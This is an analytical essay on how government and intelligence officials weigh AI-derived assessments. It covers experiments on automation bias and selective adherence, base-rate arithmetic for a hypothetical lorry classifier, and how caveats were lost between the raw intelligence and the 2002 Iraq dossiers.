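The exercise could not measure whether labeling an assessment as AI-derived changed how officials responded, because no group received the same assessments under an analyst's name. The researchers instead compared the scrutiny they saw with what is typical for other intelligence. They also wanted to find out how much technical detail officials need before they trust AI, so the discussion was about AI from the start, which likely prompted more questions about the model.

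Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because researchers were watching them. Officials have good reason to look careful in front of researchers and colleagues, and they lose nothing by asking for another source when the election is imaginary. In a real crisis, that source might take two days to arrive. The classifier also had no track record, so wariness was reasonable, but it may not last once a minister has used such a system for two years without noticing a failure.

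The comparison with ordinary intelligence is also weak because officials may trust ordinary intelligence too much. Decision-makers are short of time, and in the British system they are supposed to take an assessment's confidence rating at face value. One interviewee thought a report had failed if reading it took any skill or interpretation. The officials may therefore have trusted the classifier about as much as they should and normally trust analysts too much, or they may have trusted the classifier too little. The classifier's outputs were fictitious, so it had no accuracy to judge the officials' trust against.

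The exercise counts against a simple version of the theory that people distrust machines because they judge machine errors harshly. The officials were wary of this system even though none of them had seen it make a mistake. They may have been thinking of failures by other systems. Hughes and colleagues warn that a widely reported failure by one AI system could lead decision-makers to disregard another's output.

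Hughes and colleagues recommended a formal accreditation programme for AI systems and short expert briefings before important meetings to give officials the assurance they wanted. Officials could defer too much to an accredited system if they took accreditation as proof of accuracy, much as the West Point cadets followed useless advice more often when they heard that its source had been extensively tested. The proposal partly guards against this by having each organisation separately approve a system for a specific problem, since a classifier that is good at spotting forged videos may be poor at identifying who made them.

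The project covered only strategic decisions, the kind that permanent secretaries and ministers make. It left out operational and tactical decisions and the use of AI to justify investigations or warrant applications. Officers approving targets and detectives seeking permission to tap a phone work under different pressures.

### Attitudes since 2024

Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became part of daily life, and thought the special briefings might eventually become unnecessary. Intelligence agencies have since become much keener to use AI. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes changes at the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency to support its rapid adoption. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the CIA's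 director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology and had to be "aggressive". That spring, a false intelligence report produced with the help of AI had set US military plans in motion, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

These reports concern American agencies, and an agency can adopt AI quickly while the officials who read its assessments remain sceptical. Still, the reports are a reason not to assume that the British result, from an exercise in January 2024, describes officials today. ChatGPT was then little more than a year old. If officials now ask fewer questions, that would be sensible to the extent that they have seen evidence of better accuracy. Familiarity is a poor substitute for that evidence, because a minister can use a chatbot every day without learning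 how often a classifier misidentifies a foreign influence campaign.

### Whether describing a tool adds weight to it

An interviewee in the Turing Institute's project worried that detailed information about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it more weight and discard other sources. If so, explaining how a model works could increase undue deference rather than prevent it. For example, a minister whose briefing has two pages on a forecasting model and one line on a human source in a neighbouring country's defence ministry may conclude that the model matters more.

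Experiments on explanations have tested a similar worry, with conflicting results. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes an experiment on a predictive policing tool with retired police officers and lay people. The researchers explained the tool's output in text, pictures or a hybrid of the two. The hybrid raised the retired officers' trust without improving their decisions, as the interviewee had feared. In an experiment with serving Dutch officers, described below, a one-sentence explanation had no reliable effect on trust.

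Members of the public may be easier to reassure. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that any form of explanation made citizens trust a police algorithm's advice more. They suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, regardless of the explanation's content. In that case, an explanation could raise trust in an inaccurate system as much as in an accurate one.

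The interviewee's point was about competition between sources, which none of these experiments tested. Participants saw one algorithm's advice, with or without an explanation, whereas a minister reads several sources side by side. Researchers could test the worry directly by giving officials a file with three conflicting sources and varying only the length of the model's description. If officials moved towards the model when its description was longer but contained nothing about its accuracy, the interviewee would be right.

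### Whether to tell decision-makers that AI was involved

Officials and analysts disagree about how much to tell decision-makers about the use of AI, because the detail may add weight to a conclusion. The people Hughes and colleagues consulted generally thought that most final reports need only say that AI played a part, and that some uses might not need mentioning at all. They reasoned that the analyst remains responsible for the report and should already have reflected the model's error rates in its stated confidence. A note about software that only helped to check a source could distract the reader, but the reader needs to know if the whole assessment depends on the model's output. Hughes and colleagues propose giving everyone a plain assessment and providing technical detail to those who ask.

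The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues for giving readers far more than a finished report, which leaves out the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases she weighed. With AI tools, an analyst could record each of these steps and deliver a searchable, auditable log of the analysis instead of a summary. The log would be valuable to an inquiry, or to an aide with time to read it. A minister with ten minutes would still need somebody to summarise it, and would then have to decide how far to trust that summary.

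Merely telling members of the public that AI was involved seems to matter little, as Gallegos and colleagues found with policy messages. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the main results of Leib and colleagues' laboratory study on advice and honesty. Advice that encouraged dishonesty increased dishonest behaviour by about 15 per cent, and telling people whether a human or an AI had written it made no difference.

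Officials may react more strongly when they know that intelligence came from a model. Those in the British exercise asked harder questions for this reason, which they could not have done if the analyst had not told them. This seems the best argument for disclosure when a judgment depends on a model. The risk is that officials might reject a sound assessment. Analysts also have their own reason to stay silent, since people tend to have less trust in those who disclose that they used AI. A minister could make better use of the model's record, for example that it had issued 40 similar warnings and 11 had proved correct, than of a bare statement that a model was used.

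Analysts face a related problem when they list their sources. The podcast Intel at the Edge has a segment on whether they can cite AI in intelligence products. A reader can recheck a cited intercept and find the same words, but a language model may answer the same question differently the next day.

### Civil servants and selective adherence

The best evidence on civil servants comes from three Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023. Participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of how well a teacher would perform. The prediction contradicted other evidence, which should have served as a warning. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Most tests of automation bias lack this comparison.

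| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the human expert? | Followed advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 members of the public | No | Yes, under both labels |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert, so the machine label did not cause it.

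Selective adherence can still make a biased decision look neutral. For example, border software might flag 100 travellers from each of two countries, with equal accuracy for both. If officers then detain 60 of the flagged travellers from one country and 40 from the other, their choices lead to 50 per cent more detentions in the first group. The agency could truthfully say that software had flagged everyone it detained. An audit of the software would find nothing wrong, and only the records of which flags officers ignored would reveal the bias.

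The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and relied partly on an algorithm with discriminatory effects. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. This is plausible, but they had no comparable sample from before the scandal. Civil servants may always have differed from the public on this task, or they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

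The finding of no machine effect is more convincing because it held in all three studies, though a small effect remains possible. If half of the 1,345 civil servants saw each label and about half followed the advice, the third study would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of roughly eight percentage points, but could easily have missed a gap of three points. The task also had little to do with secrecy or war. Still, the alternative to the machine was an expert, as it would be in an intelligence service, and the officials did not prefer the machine.

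Other work on public employees addresses different questions. An experiment in *AI adoption in public administration* found widespread scepticism among managers and staff, but it measured their willingness to use AI in internal management. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive their actual caseloads from managers or from an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. This is a real example in which deferring to an algorithm over managers would have been a mistake, but it doesn't test the effect of labelling advice as algorithmic, because the analysts weren't choosing whom to believe.

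### Police officers who trusted what they already thought

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'*, looked for selective adherence among Dutch police officers. They sent a survey to about 400 officers in spring 2021 and analysed the answers of 124. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing) and, for each one, chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place police experience would favour. For instance, people who rob cash machines usually escape in fast cars, so officers would expect to catch them near the motorway.

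Officers trusted the system more when its recommendation fitted their professional judgment. Their average trust was about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 when it did and 4.9 when it did not. Officers with more trust were more likely to follow the recommendation. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of following it, so the 0.4-point gap corresponds to only about 10 per cent higher odds.

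Selten and colleagues reasonably conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly, but their claim that its advice does not overturn officers' professional judgment goes further than the data. Even when the recommendation went against their experience, officers' average trust was well above the scale's midpoint of 4. The analysis also left out a group that had received no recommendation, so it cannot show what officers would have chosen unaided, and therefore how often the system changed their minds.

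The officers' lower trust in unwelcome advice may not have been a bias. An officer who has seen many robbers head for the motorway has evidence about where the next one will go, so she has a reason to doubt a system that points elsewhere. Whether she should doubt it depends on which is more accurate, her experience or the system, and the scenarios had no correct answer that could show this. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, and the officers might have discounted a colleague's unwelcome suggestion just as much, as the participants in the second teacher study apparently would have.

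Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the Dutch benefits scandal might explain the result of their third study by having made officials less selective. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a few months before the officers took the survey. If the scandal did have that effect, it did not extend to these officers, perhaps because a hunch about motorways involves no ethnic stereotype.

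Analysts who trust a model selectively could mislead a minister who does not share the habit. Suppose that a model agrees with the regional desk in 60 cases out of 100, and that analysts pass on 55 of those agreements but only 20 of the 40 disagreements. The minister then sees the model and the desk agree 73 per cent of the time. She may conclude that both are reliable, although she would have seen them agree only 60 per cent of the time if the analysts had passed on every case. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, call for research on such biases and the organisational problems they can create.

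### Legislators and elected leaders

The evidence on legislators is too thin to support a conclusion. Experiments that give them identical advice, labelled as coming from either a human or a machine, are hard to find, and the closest studies measure something else. In *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (2021), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed a representative sample of 690 local officials in the United States about their attitudes to adopting AI. Those attitudes may not predict whether officials follow a system's advice, since a councillor could support buying a system and still overrule it, or oppose the purchase and then follow its advice because it is available.

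Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes an online experiment on whether policy evidence changes the views of elected officials. The 232 participants included mayors, city councillors, county commissioners and school board members. The evidence did not come from an algorithm, but the experiment shows that researchers can recruit elected officials for such studies. A test of the machine label would need about 375 officials to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.29, the average label effect in the experiment by Logg and colleagues that included security professionals. With 232 officials in two groups of 116, the effect would have to be d = 0.37 to give the same chance of detection.

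National legislatures are hard to run experiments on because they are small. The House of Commons has 650 members, and if a fifth of them took part, an experiment would probably detect only effects of about d = 0.5 or larger. Researchers could pool several parliaments or recruit legislators' staff, who read most of the briefings anyway. Studying ordinary people instead is easier but less informative. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants play city managers who make a forecast, receive advice attributed to an AI or a human expert, and then revise their forecast. The game also tests whether participants will consult a personal AI when they must enter a code within a time limit to get its advice. It would be useful to test this with legislators, who can consult a chatbot without telling anyone.

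Few records exist of private chatbot use by officials and legislators. AlgorithmWatch limited its inquiry into chatbots and government decisions to officials within governments, mainly in Germany and Switzerland, because freedom of information rules make their material easier to obtain. Those rules often cover parties and parliaments less fully, so researchers know least about chatbot use among the politicians who would vote on a war.

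Theory gives conflicting predictions about how senior officials and legislators respond to machine-derived advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they were accountable to others, and notes that this matters for decision-makers who are elected or very visible. It also reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. A legislator who must vote within hours on a classified assessment faces accountability, complexity and time pressure at once. Accountability may have less effect on her than on a judge, because secrecy could keep voters from learning for decades whether the assessment was right.

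According to Hughes and colleagues, the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, who received advice based on models as prime minister during the pandemic, had struggled to understand key terms, statistics and graphs. Patrick Vallance, his government's chief scientific adviser, reported that advisers elsewhere in Europe had similar complaints about their leaders. Such poor understanding could lead a prime minister to accept a model's result because he cannot question it, or to ignore it for the same reason. In either case, Johnson's advisers would have had a great deal of influence over how he interpreted the model.

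Parliamentary hearings could show how legislators use machine outputs in public, but transcripts would need careful interpretation. A member who declares the matter settled because a system identified the convoy may believe it, or she may have decided to support the strike a week earlier and be citing the most impressive source available. Her questions to other witnesses would be more revealing. If she accepts the system's finding without asking about errors but presses a human analyst on his sources, she is treating the two differently. A researcher would still have to check whether she does the same when she dislikes the system's conclusion.

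## How uncertainty drops out between the model and the decision-maker

A model's conclusion can sound far more certain when it reaches a minister than it did in the model's output, even if everyone who reworded it wrote only true sentences.

### From an alert to a briefing line

Suppose the deputy minister's army photographs 100,000 lorries a month near the border, and 100 of them carry ammunition under civilian cover. A classifier that checks every photograph flags 95 per cent of the ammunition lorries and 1 per cent of the others, so it issues 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Only about 8.7 per cent of the 1,094 alerts are correct.

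The general rule needs three numbers. Write p for the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real, s for the share of real cases that the system catches, and f for the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. Then

chance that an alert is right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Only s and f describe the classifier, while p describes the traffic. If 1 lorry in 100 carried ammunition, the same classifier's alerts would be right 49 per cent of the time, and if 1 in 10 did, 91 per cent. On a test set in which half the pictures show ammunition lorries, 99 per cent of its alerts would be right. A contractor could truthfully advertise the 99 per cent figure, though it is about eleven times the figure for the real road.

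Some information is lost before anyone writes anything. The model gives each lorry a score between 0 and 1, and an engineer picks the cut-off above which the screen shows an alert. Suppose 120 alerts have scores above 0.98 and 60 of them are right, while only 35 of the other 974 are right. An alert in the first group has a 50 per cent chance of being right and one in the second has a less than 4 per cent chance, but they look identical on the screen.

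| Step | Wording | What the next reader no longer has |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A score of 0.83 | How often lorries with this score carry ammunition |
| Cut-off | An alert | The score, and the reason for the cut-off |
| Analyst's sentence | "Flagged by a system that clears 99 per cent of innocent lorries" | How rare ammunition lorries are |
| Key judgment | "A system that is 99 per cent accurate identified an ammunition lorry" | Which errors the 99 per cent refers to |
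| Briefing line | "We have identified ammunition moving towards the border" | Any sign that a classifier was involved or could be wrong |

The analyst's sentence is true, but a hurried reader can easily conclude, wrongly, that because the system clears 99 per cent of innocent lorries, 99 per cent of the lorries it flags are guilty. The accuracy figure in the key judgment is also true, since the classifier is right about 98,996 of the 100,000 lorries, but a system that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9 per cent of them. The error is in the word "identified", which presents a chance of roughly 1 in 12 as a fact.

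How much this matters depends on the decision. If the minister has soldiers search flagged lorries, they will find ammunition in about one in 12, compared with one in 1,000 if they searched lorries at random. If she orders air strikes on flagged lorries, her pilots will hit more than ten innocent lorries for each one carrying ammunition.

Without the error rates, a serious change can also look minor. If the number of ammunition lorries tripled to 300 a month, alerts would rise only from 1,094 to 1,282, because most alerts are false in both months. A minister who sees only the monthly totals would see an increase of about 17 per cent and might reasonably do nothing.

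### Uncertainty absorption

The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon named this process "uncertainty absorption" in their book *Organizations* (1958). It happens when people draw inferences from a body of evidence and then pass on the inferences instead of the evidence. The recipient can check whether the message is consistent with itself and with other messages, but otherwise has to accept or reject it largely according to what she knows about the sender.

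March and Simon did not regard this as a malfunction. No organisation could work if every fact reached the top with all its evidence attached, and a minister would not have time to both examine 1,094 photographs and govern. But they saw that absorption gives influence to whoever does it, because colleagues further up treat that person's inferences as facts. They also expected more absorption close to the source when the material is complex and the organisation lacks a good vocabulary for describing it.

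The engineer who sets a classifier's cut-off decides how many innocent lorries the army will suspect for each guilty one it catches, and few people above him have the technical vocabulary to question that choice. A human analyst also leaves out uncertainty when she reports a conclusion, but she does so one report at a time and may remember her doubts if the minister asks. The engineer's choice applies to every later lorry, and he may have moved to another company by the time anyone asks about it.

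A cut-off can also be reused for a decision it wasn't chosen for. An officer protecting a convoy wants a low cut-off, because a missed ammunition lorry could kill his soldiers and a false alarm wastes ten minutes. If the foreign ministry later counts the same alerts to accuse the neighbour of smuggling arms, it is using a standard of proof that somebody chose for protecting a convoy.

### The Turing Institute's "dimensionality reduction"

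Hughes and colleagues propose a deliberate version of this compression for British intelligence, which they call dimensionality reduction, after the statistical practice of describing data with fewer variables. An analyst starts with technical measures, such as error rates at different cut-offs, and the provenance of the model and its training data. She simplifies these into two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency. She then combines the two into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which helps her choose the wording and confidence statement in the final assessment.

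The merging hides differences that could affect what a minister should do next. A model that is usually excellent but sometimes fails badly might get the same middling rating as one that is mediocre in the same way every week. A second photograph of the lorry could expose a one-off error by the erratic model, but the mediocre model would probably repeat its mistake, so the minister would need a different kind of source.

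Provenance is lost most completely, because neither accuracy nor consistency measures it. Once the analyst has reduced two models to ratings, readers cannot tell whether the models share training data.

The base rate could get lost too. The measures that Hughes and colleagues want analysts to have include precision, the share of alerts that are right. The lorry classifier's precision would be 8.7 per cent on real traffic and 99 per cent on the balanced test set. The scheme protects the minister only if the analyst knows which figure she has. A rating of "high statistical confidence" would fairly describe the software but would be dangerously misleading if applied to any single alert.

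### Words for probabilities

The last stage of the scheme turns the analyst's judgment into words from a verbal probability scale. Britain uses the Probability Yardstick, and American agencies use a scale from a 2015 directive by the Director of National Intelligence.

| British term | Probability | American term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
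| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probably | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its bands, and the 8.7 per cent chance that a flagged lorry is carrying ammunition falls into one. An analyst would probably round it to "highly unlikely". She could then truthfully report either that a flagged lorry is highly unlikely to carry ammunition or that it is about 87 times as likely to carry it as the average lorry, and a reader given only one of these statements would not guess the other.

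Allies who share assessments can also misread each other, because a probability of 40 per cent is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. Even within one country, a single word can hide how uncertain a forecast is. The minister's 70 per cent forecast of an incursion is "likely" on both scales, but its plausible range of 45 to 85 per cent runs from "roughly even chance" to "very likely" on the American scale.

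Both countries also ask analysts to rate their analytic confidence. The classifier's known errors should affect the probability, while the concern that nobody has tested it in snow should affect the confidence rating. A merged rating that feeds both makes them harder to keep separate. *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, by Isaksen and McNaught, reports that analysts and readers already sometimes confuse likelihood with confidence, and that the profession has no established method for arriving at the probabilities. Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten senior users of military intelligence in Norway, most of them generals or admirals, and eight analysts. Both groups generally found it difficult to think about uncertainty analytically.

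The compression still helps a busy reader a lot. She can compare a classifier's finding with an agent's report without learning what precision means, and the analyst has to commit to a judgment instead of handing over a page of statistics. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes another reason some experts hold back: they fear that stating uncertainty explicitly makes their knowledge seem more exact than it is. It responds that decision-makers who aren't told how strong the evidence is will have to guess. That seems right, though whether readers understand the official terms as the scales define them is a question for experiments.

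The minister in the lorry example could act directly on "Of every 12 lorries flagged, about 1 carries ammunition", which is as short as the sentence about clearing 99 per cent of innocent lorries, so brevity is not really the problem. Someone has to choose which number to pass on, and the analyst is well placed to do it because she may be the last person in the chain who knows both the error rates and the traffic. Isaksen and McNaught suggest varying the amount of detail to suit the problem instead of using one standard format. Their interviewees liked the idea, although none had worked that way.

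### Iraq, 2002

Uncertainty dropped out in this way long before classifiers existed. The best-documented case is the intelligence on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons before the invasion of March 2003. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), made up of the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials, issued classified assessments, and on 24 September 2002 the government published a dossier based on them. After the invasion, when searches had found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons, a committee under Lord Butler compared the raw reports, the assessments and the dossier. Its 2004 report, the Butler Review, lets readers trace individual caveats from one document to the next.

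Some certainty was added between the raw reports and the assessment. On 9 September 2002 the JIC judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and that Saddam Hussein was prepared to use them. Four reports from three sources influenced this assessment. Most of the informants behind one report had assumed, without direct knowledge, that Iraq had chemical weapons. Another source was repeating what his circle regarded as common knowledge. Butler's committee was struck by how thin the basis was for such firm judgments.

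The JIC called the intelligence "sporadic and patchy" in March and wrote in its 9 September assessment that "intelligence remains limited". But these warnings appeared in the body of the papers rather than in the Key Judgements at the front, so a minister who read only the first page would have missed them.

More uncertainty was lost when officials turned the assessments into a public dossier. They left out the plain warnings. Instead, they wrote that intelligence could not reveal everything but gave a fuller picture, and that the need to protect sources limited the detail they could publish. Butler's committee thought this might have led readers to believe that firmer evidence lay behind the text. The dossier also used more certain verbs. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of the later Iraq Inquiry's report, compares a JIC statement that recent intelligence "indicates"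 production of chemical and biological weapons with the dossier's summary, which said the JIC judged that Iraq had continued to produce them. Finally, the prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

The dossier's most famous claim lost a different kind of caveat. An intelligence report gave an average of 20 minutes and a maximum of 45 for moving chemical or biological munitions into place for an attack. The officials who drafted the assessment believed this meant moving battlefield munitions from forward stores to nearby units, but they left that judgment out. The dossier's summary stated that some weapons were "deployable within 45 minutes", and some newspapers took this to include ballistic missiles. Blair later said he had not known until after the war that the claim referred to battlefield weapons. A probability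 scale would not have prevented this misunderstanding, because the missing information was the type of weapon.

The dossier kept some caveats and dropped others. Iraq had been trying to buy aluminium tubes that might have been usable in centrifuges for enriching uranium. The dossier included the JIC's warning that no definitive intelligence linked the tubes to a nuclear programme, but left out that they would first need substantial re-engineering, including shortening and the removal of metal from inside and outside. Butler's committee thought this omission materially strengthened the impression that the tubes were suitable for centrifuges.

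The purpose of an assessment could disappear too. The JIC had written its August and September papers partly for military planners, who had to prepare in case Iraq used chemical weapons. Leaning towards the worst case is sensible when the alternative is to send soldiers without protective suits. The dossier then reused those judgments to tell the public what Iraq had, much as the foreign ministry in the lorry example reuses a cut-off chosen to protect a convoy.

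In the United States, the certainty was already in the classified document. PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee found that conclusions in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American agencies, were overstated or not supported by the underlying reports. The committee attributed this partly to "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying over the doubts about them.

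Doubts in one agency could also fail to reach another. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* recounts that by October 2002, State Department analysts believed that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were probably not authentic. The CIA did not obtain and examine the documents until well after they became available, and it continued to assess that Iraq was seeking uranium from Africa.

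The CIA's public paper of October 2002 then removed more of the uncertainty. The classified estimate had admitted, before guessing the size of Iraq's chemical stockpile, that analysts had little specific information about it. The public version gave a guess without that admission. The paper supposedly summarised the estimate, but Prados notes in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft existed in July 2002, before Congress had insisted on the estimate, so the paper was not simply a summary with the caveats removed.

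The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) found that some of the administration's inaccurate statements did not rest on the intelligence community's judgments, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. Better caveats in the assessments would not have stopped officials from adding their own claims.

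### Would the caveats have helped?

Keeping every caveat might not have changed Britain's decision on Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry (2016) found that public statements from late 2001 onwards conveyed more certainty than the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments. But it also found nothing in the assessments before July 2002 that would have made policymakers question the basic belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and meant to keep them. A minister who read those assessments in full would have learned that the details were uncertain and still reached the wrong main conclusion.

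The public and Parliament, however, saw only the dossier. Butler's committee found no deliberate distortion and accepted that the dossier's statements stayed within the outer limits of the available intelligence. But it called the loss of the warnings a serious weakness, and thought that publishing the text in the JIC's name had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. The government had wanted that name for its credibility, and a spokesman might use the phrase "an AI system identified the convoy" for much the same reason.

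A review of British intelligence published by the CIA notes that Butler's report made no damning finding about "layering" and treated most of the causes as specific to Iraq. That fairly describes the report's tone, but Butler's committee did warn that worst-case estimates had lost their caveats and become the prevailing view. This sounds like a milder version of what the senators described, and if it is, agencies in more than one country had the same habit.

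Butler's committee found that some readers saw careful distinctions between "intelligence indicates" and "intelligence shows", although the drafters had no agreed glossary and were using ordinary language. The British government responded to the review by creating a professional head of intelligence assessment, whose office now sets analytical standards. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* records that the former JIC chairman John Scarlett told the Iraq Inquiry that the front page of each assessment since July 2004 had carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence behind it. A hurried minister will see the warning there, but an aide can still leave it out of a briefing line.

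### What machines may worsen and improve

The problem therefore predates machines, but they can add steps at which doubt disappears. Suppose one model transcribes an intercepted call, another translates it and a third classifies it as threatening or harmless. If each is right 95 per cent of the time when its input is correct, and any mistake spoils the result, the chain is right about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The last model may still report 95 per cent confidence, because its score assumes the translation is correct. This resembles layering, except that no analyst has read the earlier judgment and decided to trust it. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors in such chains can also interact in unforeseen ways. A language model that summarises the result may then drop a hedge, as an aide might.

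The 86 per cent figure holds only if the models' reliability stays the same. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91 per cent of cases, as real-world conditions diverged from their training data. If the lorry classifier's rate of false flags rose from 1 to 2 per cent, the share of correct alerts would fall from 8.7 to about 4.5 per cent. Clearing 98 per cent of innocent lorries sounds hardly different from clearing 99 per cent, and a report that quoted last year's test would not show the change.

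Lost provenance could cause even more trouble by creating agreement that looks like confirmation. In 2002 the JIC treated a new report about mobile fermentation units as confirming an earlier source's story of mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The new informant had not connected the units with such weapons, and Butler's committee thought that his report only complemented the earlier one. The officials could at least go back and compare what the two people had said. If two allied services flag the same lorry with software built on the same underlying model, neither may know enough about the other's system to notice that both alerts come from one source. A feedback loop would make this worse. Cameras sent to roads where the model has already raised alerts will produce more alerts from those roads, and Hughes and colleagues expect that feeding such data to a model would make its biased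 outputs more confident.

It is not yet known whether people drop caveats more readily when a machine supplied the conclusion. It is plausible, because an analyst who writes "I think this lorry is carrying ammunition" invites the minister to ask how sure she is, whereas "99 per cent" seems to make the question unnecessary. A researcher could test this by giving aides the same one-page assessment, attributed to either an analyst or a model, and asking each aide for a single briefing line. The result would be evidence of false authority only if aides dropped more caveats when the assessment was attributed to a model.

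Software could also preserve the uncertainty that people have tended to leave out. Butler's committee had to trace each caveat after the Iraq war by comparing documents side by side. The searchable log proposed in The Cipher Brief could also hold the original score, the cut-off, the model version and every later rewording, so that an aide could trace "identified" back to 0.83. Stored probabilities would let a service check the accuracy of its own judgments. An official interviewed by Hughes and colleagues suggested using AI to estimate how accurate past key judgments had been.

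Such checks need cases with known outcomes. If a model's 70 per cent forecasts came true only 55 per cent of the time, a service would need about 80 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing. The lorry classifier produces that many alerts in three days, but soldiers must search the flagged lorries to establish whether the alerts were correct, and search a sample of the others to see what it missed. A model that forecasts border incursions might take decades to produce enough cases.

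## Experiments on what readers do with numbers, hedges and confidence ratings

Many intelligence officers avoid giving probabilities as numbers because they fear a number makes a guess look like a measurement. In the main experiment on this question, numbers did not make national security professionals more willing to act, and in one scenario made them more cautious. Vague words and repeated summarising, by people or language models, seem to do more damage than numbers.

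### Numbers and the appearance of rigour

US intelligence officials have shared the fear that numerical probabilities create an illusion of rigour. A 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate said that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) sets out testable predictions based on this fear. If the fear is justified, officials who see numbers should support risky actions more, react more strongly to both good and bad odds, or feel less need for further information.

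The participants were 407 students on two advanced US military courses. Most were American officers with the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, or the naval equivalent, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. At the National War College, 208 of them read about three imaginary decisions: a raid to rescue hostages, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. The odds in each could be good, middling or poor. Some participants saw the odds in words and others in percentages. All used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information. The other 199, at Air University, read only the hostage scenario, with middling odds. An online sample of 1,458 Americans completed the full set of scenarios.

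| Group and scenario | Change in support when the odds were in numbers | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| War College, all scenarios | −0.10 | Yes |
| War College, hostages, middling odds | −0.92 | No |
| Air University, hostages, middling odds | −0.81 | No |
| Online sample, all scenarios | −0.45 | No |

The War College group as a whole hardly reacted to the format. Of its nine combinations of topic and odds, only the hostage raid with middling odds gave a significant result, and nine tests produce at least one such result by chance more than a third of the time. But the Air University group showed the same effect at almost the same size, so it is probably real. The War College average suggests that the feared effect is small at most, since it would be surprising if numbers raised support by more than about 0.2 points. Numbers also made people more willing to wait, with support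 for delaying the decision rising from 3.14 to 4.11 at Air University.

However, the words and the numbers may not have described the same raid. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 into seven equal bands, one for each term, and used a round figure near the middle of each, so "unlikely" became 35 per cent. Most readers seem to take the word to mean much less. In an older review by Mosteller and Youtz, which Friedman and colleagues use for a different check, people typically took "unlikely" to mean 16 per cent, "likely" 69 and "very likely" 85. An officer who read the words that way would have seen a 59 per cent chance of bringing the hostages back (0.69 × 0.85) and a 16 per cent risk of harming civilians. An officer who read the numbers saw a 52 per cent chance (0.65 × 0.80) and a 35 per cent risk. Officers could have liked the plan less in numbers simply because those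 odds were worse. The survey listed the seven terms in order, which may have brought readings of the words closer to the numbers.

If this explains the caution, the experiment is weaker evidence against an illusion of rigour than it looks, because the worse odds could have hidden a small one. In that case, it is better evidence against using words, which made a risky raid look safer than the analysts meant.

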